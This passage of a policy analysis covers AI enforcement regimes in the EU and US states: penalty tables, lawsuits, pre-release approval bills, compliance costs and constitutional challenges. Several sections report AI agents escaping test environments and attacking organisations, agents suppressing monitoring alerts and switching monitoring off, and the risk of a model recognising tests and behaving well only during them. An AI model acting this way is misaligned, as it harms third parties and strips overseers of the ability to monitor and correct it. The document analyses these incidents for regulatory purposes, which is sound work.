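Illinois protects good-faith disclosure of any violation of its act. The provision does not specify who may receive a disclosure, so METR thinks it may cover disclosures to the press. In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law, and they can report to the AI Office through an online tool. A whistleblower can point an investigator to the right document but may have seen only part of what happened, so the regulator still needs the power to obtain other evidence.

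### What a breach can cost

| Law | Main powers | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU AI Office) | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (national authorities) | Demand the technical file, order corrections, withdraw systems | The same for most duties of developers and deployers; for small companies, whichever is lower | From December 2027 for Annex III |
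| GDPR, missing DPIA (data protection authorities) | Inspect, and order a company to stop using data | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | Since May 2018 |
| SB 53 (California attorney general) | Sue for penalties | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Privacy regulations (California privacy agency and attorney general) | Demand risk assessments | $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if intentional, before inflation adjustments | Since 1 January 2026; automated decisions from 2027 |
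| RAISE Act (New York) | Rules and supervision by the Department of Financial Services; suits by the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Receive redacted audits, require a disclosure statement | Similar to California's; also $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
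| Automated Decision-Making Technology act (Colorado attorney general) | Sue under consumer protection law | $20,000 per violation | From 1 January 2027 |

A deployer that skips its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may avoid the AI Act's 3% fine. The Act's list of duties whose breach can lead to that fine, as adopted in 2024, includes the deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA under Article 27. Each member state has to set its own penalty for skipping the FRIA.

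For actions brought before 1 January 2030, Colorado's attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice of any breach that can be cured, and can sue only if the company doesn't correct it in time. Suppose a lender rejects 3,000 applicants in early 2027 without telling them that software played a part. If the attorney general finds out in June, the lender can avoid a lawsuit by sending letters in August that disclose this. The applicants get the letters sooner than a court could have ordered, but perhaps too late to buy the home they wanted. A lender that expects this has little financial reason to comply before it receives notice.

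The gap between the EU and the states is widest for the biggest developers. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). On a turnover of that size,

maximum EU fine = 3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

The actual limit depends on turnover in the previous financial year, when OpenAI was smaller. The €15 million alternative sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is 1/1,500 of the EU maximum and about ten and a half minutes of revenue at that rate.

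A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

chance of getting caught × fine > gain from the breach.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of promised tests, and had a 20% chance of getting caught. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would give an expected fine of $200,000, and the attorney general would have to prove 500 separate violations for the expected fine to equal the gain. The EU maximum would give an expected fine of $300 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies also worry about customers and staff, so these figures overstate the EU's advantage and understate the deterrent in California. Still, a $1 million fine seems unlikely to change the developer's decision.

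Both states originally planned higher penalties. The California Legislature cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million during the bill's passage. New York's 2026 amendment reduced its penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California can fine a developer for a missing or inadequate document, a prohibited false statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow its own framework, according to the statute as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026). The amount depends on how severe the violation was, so the fine for a late document will probably be below the maximum.

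### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models seems to have become public yet. The EU is closest to a case. In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had escaped test environments that summer. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit anyone based in the EU. She cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

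The Commission may treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would breach an assessment duty. But the AI Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in development that are not yet on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests. The Commission can point out that the Code asks developers to assess risk throughout development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. The Commission's case would be stronger if some of the agents ran on a model that was already on sale.

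California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but none under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about safety. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish incidents, so Bonta presents this as deception. Unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still support a claim.

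The older law also lets him seek more. SB 53 provides for a fine, while the suit seeks court orders, repayment, surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million users.

OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has found. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. California Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in those reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, so a developer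 that discloses more may be easier to sue.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation under SB 53. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at the model's cybersecurity rating. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could check the release against the framework because the framework is public, as SB 53 requires.

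Data protection authorities have enforced assessment duties for longer, though often leniently. In 2020 Finland's authority fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for tracking employees' vehicles without a data protection impact assessment. In October 2023 the UK's Information Commissioner issued a preliminary notice against Snapchat's owner, Snap, because it had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot My AI, particularly to children. Snap revised its assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a fine. By then, Snap had offered the chatbot to British users for about a year, so the revised assessment came too late to inform the launch.

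### Withdrawal, deletion and private lawsuits

An order to stop can cost a company more than a fine. The AI Office can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and national authorities can do the same with high-risk systems. With annual sales of $50 billion, OpenAI would lose as much as the $1.5 billion fine if it stopped selling for 11 days. Withdrawal works well for a model that runs on the developer's computers, but does little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

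US regulators have also made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered the company to delete the images and any algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid's software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the company had not tested the software's accuracy or considered the risks to customers before using it. Both cases relied on general consumer protection law, so a regulator doesn't always need an impact assessment statute to punish a company for not assessing its system.

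Private lawsuits can be expensive too. Erin Kistler argues that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets minimum damages of $100 per person for a wilful violation, applies to Eightfold. If a court agrees and a million applicants join the class, damages for a wilful violation would total at least $100 million, a hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Colorado's new act gives people no such right to sue. It only specifies how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases brought under existing law.

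In the EU, people can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would help someone hurt by a faulty medical device but not an applicant rejected because of a biased score.

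### Approval before release

All these penalties come after the breach. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the developer could not pay for the damage, and no fine would undo it. Several proposals would therefore let the US government act earlier. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, House members unveiled a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for mandatory independent audits and for binding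 safety standards set by government, not AI companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills that were before Congress or in draft by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Before release | Who evaluates the model |
|---|---|---|
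| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

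Requiring approval before release changes who bears the risk when tests are inconclusive. Under SB 53, the developer can release the model anyway, and the state would have to prove a breach afterwards. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay off the market until the developer obtained approval. Waiting is a large advantage if the danger is real and irreversible, but otherwise it is an expensive delay. Approval is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. A dangerous model could be approved because it recognised the tests and behaved well during them, and the developer could then cite the approval in its defence.

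The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would also come too late to prevent an accident like the one in July, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to that problem because government evaluators would test models before internal use as well. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim says would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. But most of the Act's measures, apart from emergency orders to halt, would start 18 months after the bill became law, so not before mid-2028.

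The government has already controlled releases without a clear law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). In August five Democratic senators complained that the standards for such reviews were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising this approach. Published criteria would at least let developers know what they have to prove.

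### Whether regulators are ready

Approval would need more specialists than punishment does, because someone has to examine every model, not just those that cause trouble. The July version of the FRONTIER Act said little about the office that would enforce it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint its head with no set process or Senate confirmation, although this person would be among the world's most important AI regulators. The same version did give the office useful information. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists yearly compliance audits and a public registry of developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the registry would require companies to disclose their owners, and that a federal watchdog would report every year on whether auditors remain independent.

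California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which will house a new AI office. The department has broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also has experience with incident reports, because banks and insurers have had to report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours since 2017. But judging whether a model could help make a weapon takes different skills from examining a bank's security, and the new office will have to hire people who have them.

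In 2025 the European Commission counted more than 125 staff at the AI Office, but some of them work on research funding and innovation, not enforcement. National authorities are further behind on staffing. Regulators also need lawyers who can defend a decision against companies with far larger legal budgets. The AI Office may soon have to defend one, because OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge any fine in the EU's courts, first by disputing whether the Act covers models in testing.

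## Costs, court challenges and the retreat in Colorado and the EU

In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest US law on AI decisions, then repealed most of it two years later, before any company had to comply. The EU kept its requirements for high-risk AI systems but postponed them by at least a year. Companies in both places complained about the cost and timing, and some in the United States also argued that such laws are unconstitutional.

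### Colorado's 2024 act

The 2024 act covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people by race, sex, age and similar characteristics. An employer with a hiring tool would have needed a written risk management programme and an annual impact assessment. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) lists the assessment's required contents, including the tool's uses, foreseeable risks of discrimination, data, known limitations and monitoring plan.

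The duty of care required companies to try to prevent discrimination as well as complete this paperwork. An employer whose tool discriminated could defend itself by showing that it had followed a recognised framework such as NIST's, but an assessment it wrote and then ignored would have been poor evidence of care. Companies also had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination they discovered.

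The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, and in a special session that August legislators agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts. In March 2026 he released a framework that replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

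### xAI's lawsuit and the court order

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It argued that the act would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice and would burden commerce between states. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April. This was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law.

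The Justice Department argues on equal protection grounds that a company that must look for differences between groups, and may be liable for them, will adjust its system until they disappear, which means treating people differently by race or sex. The act's weakest point was its exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, because it expressly allowed some unequal treatment. The department's broader argument is less convincing. The act targeted unlawful differences, and since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, US employers have had to justify selection methods that disproportionately exclude one group. A company can also respond to a disparity by removing a feature that does not predict job performance, without setting different standards for different groups.

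No court has ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a pause that both sides had requested because the legislature was likely to change the act. The order, available in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, still matters despite the repeal because it also covers any law enacted in the same session to replace the 2024 act. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request an injunction, and the attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

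The replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but this order could prevent the attorney general from enforcing it for the first few months. For example, if the attorney general adopted the rules on 20 December 2026, xAI would have until 17 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 April, the attorney general could not penalise anything a company did before 16 April. The order isn't limited to violations by xAI, so a lender that sent no notices in February would apparently avoid a penalty too. The case was still open in mid-November, and the docket showed no order lifting the pause.

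### Why Colorado repealed it

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. He had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and he and the technology industry had argued ever since that it could hold back innovation. Polis and Weiser also worried about a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation", quoted in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Under such a patchwork, a company that sells one hiring tool nationwide might have to document it differently for each state.

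Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Elsewhere, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas narrowed its own before passing it.

EPIC objects that the repeal removed the original act's main safety and testing requirements, including the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. People also can't sue under the new act to enforce the rights they keep. In October EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked the attorney general to strengthen the rules that will implement the new act.

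The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), thinks companies may keep testing and assessing their systems anyway. The new act voids contracts that shift a developer's share of the liability for discrimination to a deployer, or the reverse. A developer that can't pass on the cost of a lawsuit has a reason to find problems before its customers do. Some deployers may also still need an assessment under the older Colorado Privacy Act.

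This incentive depends on someone suing, and applicants rarely have the evidence to sue. The 2024 act would have produced some of that evidence, because the attorney general could have demanded the yearly assessments. Under the new act, a developer may decide that a bias test is more likely to help a plaintiff than to protect the company. Connecticut's 2026 law addresses that worry more directly by letting courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases.

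### Why the EU postponed its duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The standards bodies missed the Commission's end-of-April 2025 deadline for finishing their work. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and many were late. Under that timetable, companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to explain the requirements, and in some countries without a working authority to consult.

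In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules put European firms at a disadvantage.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council rejected the flexible start and fixed those deadlines as the start dates. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but the duties will begin even if some standards are late again, as seems likely.

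Unlike Colorado, the EU kept the substance of its duties, including risk management, conformity assessments and the FRIA. Critics of the delay object most strongly to its effect on systems already on the market, which stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Postponing the start date for Annex III systems gives developers 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market. The Commission explained in its proposal that if a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. A developer could therefore sell a screening tool to one employer in November 2027 and sell the same version, still exempt, to hundreds of others in 2028 and 2029.

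Product law commonly exempts existing products, because a manufacturer can't easily redesign what it has already sold. That reason is weaker for software, which a developer can update everywhere at once. Few employers want a tool that hasn't changed since 2027, which will limit how long developers rely on the exemption. But a developer that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid large improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer. Developers and authorities will probably disagree about whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design.

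### What compliance costs

Most published cost figures are forecasts from before the rules applied, and they depend heavily on what the company already does.

| Estimate | Amount | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021: developer's work on one high-risk system | €6,000 to €7,000 | An average system costing about €170,000 |
| Same: checking that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 | One system |
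| Same: deployer's human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | Staff time, where the use requires it |
| Study for the Commission, 2021: quality management | €193,000 to €330,000, then about €71,000 a year | A company that starts with no such system |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021: the whole AI Act | €31 billion over five years | High compliance costs across the European economy |
| California's privacy agency, 2024: draft privacy regulations | $3.5 billion in the first year | About 52,000 businesses; includes cybersecurity audits |
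| Same agency, 2025: narrowed draft | About $1.2 billion in the first year | Fewer uses of data and software covered |

By the Commission's figures, the developer's work and the compliance check together cost 5% to 9% of the price of an average system. Human oversight costs far more when a product has many customers. If 300 banks buy one credit-scoring system, the developer spends at most €14,500 on compliance, while the banks together spend €1.5 million to €2.4 million a year on people to supervise the system. Simplifying the developer's paperwork would therefore cut only a small part of the total compliance cost of widely used systems.

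Small companies have a stronger complaint about costs. A start-up with one product could pay more to set up a quality management system than to build the product. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, used costs like these to argue that a business with €10 million in turnover could spend up to €400,000 on one high-risk system. Researchers at the think tank CEPS, which had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the €31 billion total misused their figures. They said it relied on an extra cost of 17% that applied only to companies doing none of the required work already, and that most AI systems aren't high-risk. The reply is persuasive about the total, but it doesn't reduce the cost for a start-up that has no quality management system.

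California's original estimate comes to about $67,000 per business in the first year. The agency cut the total by almost two-thirds, mainly by narrowing what the rules cover, for instance to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. The lower total therefore doesn't show that the same protection became cheaper.

Colorado has no comparable figure. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses. He asks for a grace period or at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. His request for a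 cost analysis is reasonable whatever one thinks of the rules, because the state is choosing between versions without knowing what each would cost.

### Why benefits are harder to count

California's agency also estimated that benefits would rise from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. Nearly all of the attention went to the costs, but the benefit figures deserve at least as much suspicion. They measure the cybercrime losses that the security audits would prevent. The agency put no comparable value on fairer decisions or on people's ability to challenge them, so the figures can't justify the risk assessments or the rules on automated decisions.

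A company can calculate the cost of an assessment from its invoices and working hours, but calculating the benefit would require knowing how many wrongful rejections the assessment prevented and how much each would have harmed the person. The experiments and case studies so far don't measure this, and Colorado's act never ran long enough to provide any data.

We can still ask how often assessments would have to work to justify their cost. If an assessment costs €20,000 and leads the city council to fix the hiring tool that wrongly puts 120 people a year below the cut-off, the council has paid €167 for each person who regains a fair chance of an interview in the first year. If only one assessment in ten uncovers such a fault, the figure is €1,667. People who disagree about whether that price is too high mostly disagree about how often assessments change a system, which researchers could measure,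 and much less about what an interview is worth.

### Compelled speech

Americans have a constitutional right not to speak, and courts extend it to companies. A law that makes a business write an assessment of its own risks compels speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts apply one of three tests, and which one they choose often decides the case.

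| Test | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

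The most important case on impact assessments concerns a 2022 California law that required online businesses to write a data protection impact assessment for every service that children were likely to use. Each business had to consider, among other things, whether the service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and then make a timed plan to reduce the risks. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

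California argued that the assessments were incidental to data protection and stayed confidential. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) rejected both arguments for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He reasoned that speech can be compelled even if only the government reads it, and that a business can't estimate the risk that a child will see harmful material without first deciding what is harmful. For example, if a student researching eating disorders for school might be shown more material about them, the business would have to judge whether that material could hurt her. The court applied strict scrutiny and kept the assessment requirement blocked because the state could have encouraged voluntary content filters or educated parents instead.

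The ruling leaves room for some impact assessments. Smith wrote that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk "might not create a problem", and he distinguished the children's law from California's general privacy law, which he said requires factual information such as the number of privacy requests. In March 2026 the same judges lifted much of a second injunction against the children's law (Smith, 2026, *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*), but the assessment duty was not part of that appeal and remains blocked.

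California's newer privacy regulations fall between these examples. A business must identify the negative effects of its own processing, which takes judgement and goes well beyond counting requests. But it doesn't have to judge what other people publish, which matters because censorship was the main issue in the children's case. The business can also leave those effects out of the report that regulators may demand, which probably makes the rules easier to defend in court.

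Another xAI lawsuit may clarify how much disclosure states can require. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI asked a federal court to block the law. On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech and warned of "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure because the companies otherwise control what the public can learn about their models.

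Sokhansanj and Arnold include SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that such rulings could affect, and they advise legislators to ask for facts about products rather than contested judgements. A frontier framework fits this advice fairly well, since it describes what the developer does. A summary of catastrophic risks is easier to challenge. The Ninth Circuit has blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger, and they also disagree about AI catastrophes. However, businesses had to repeat the state's view in those warnings, whereas SB 53 lets a developer reach its own conclusion and say that the risk is low. Test results and audit figures should be safer than either a framework or a risk summary, so New York City's impact ratios are probably easier to defend than a written account of a tool's social effects.

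### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 different state regimes. The order could not cancel state laws itself. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order instead told agencies to prepare lawsuits, guidance and conditions on federal funding. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that only the Justice Department met the order's deadline of 11 March, by setting up a task force to sue states. The department then joined xAI's case against Colorado.

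In a draft policy statement in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued that state liability for discrimination puts pressure on developers to alter their models' outputs, and that the altered outputs could deceive users. Federal law already prohibits deceptive business practices, and it prevails when a company can't obey both federal and state law. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC thinks this argument may apply even to Colorado's replacement act.

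The FTC's theory seems a stretch, because a lender can tell an applicant that it used software, correct her data and have an employee review her case without changing the software's outputs. The act's liability provisions mostly apply discrimination law that already existed, so the theory would also threaten ordinary civil rights claims against companies that use software. A policy statement is also only the agency's opinion, and a company couldn't safely rely on it until a court accepted it.

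EPIC has opposed each of these moves and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is slightly too broad, because an agency can override state law with a valid regulation if Congress has authorized it. But Congress has not given any agency general authority over state AI rules.

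Congress could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported a similar ban, while its attorney general, Phil Weiser, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the one in the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, has since revised her own FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place.

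A single national standard would spare companies duplicated work and would cover states that have no law, where a model that can help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous. But if Congress overrides state laws before it agrees on federal duties, companies get relief immediately, while the people those laws protect have to wait for a replacement that may never pass.
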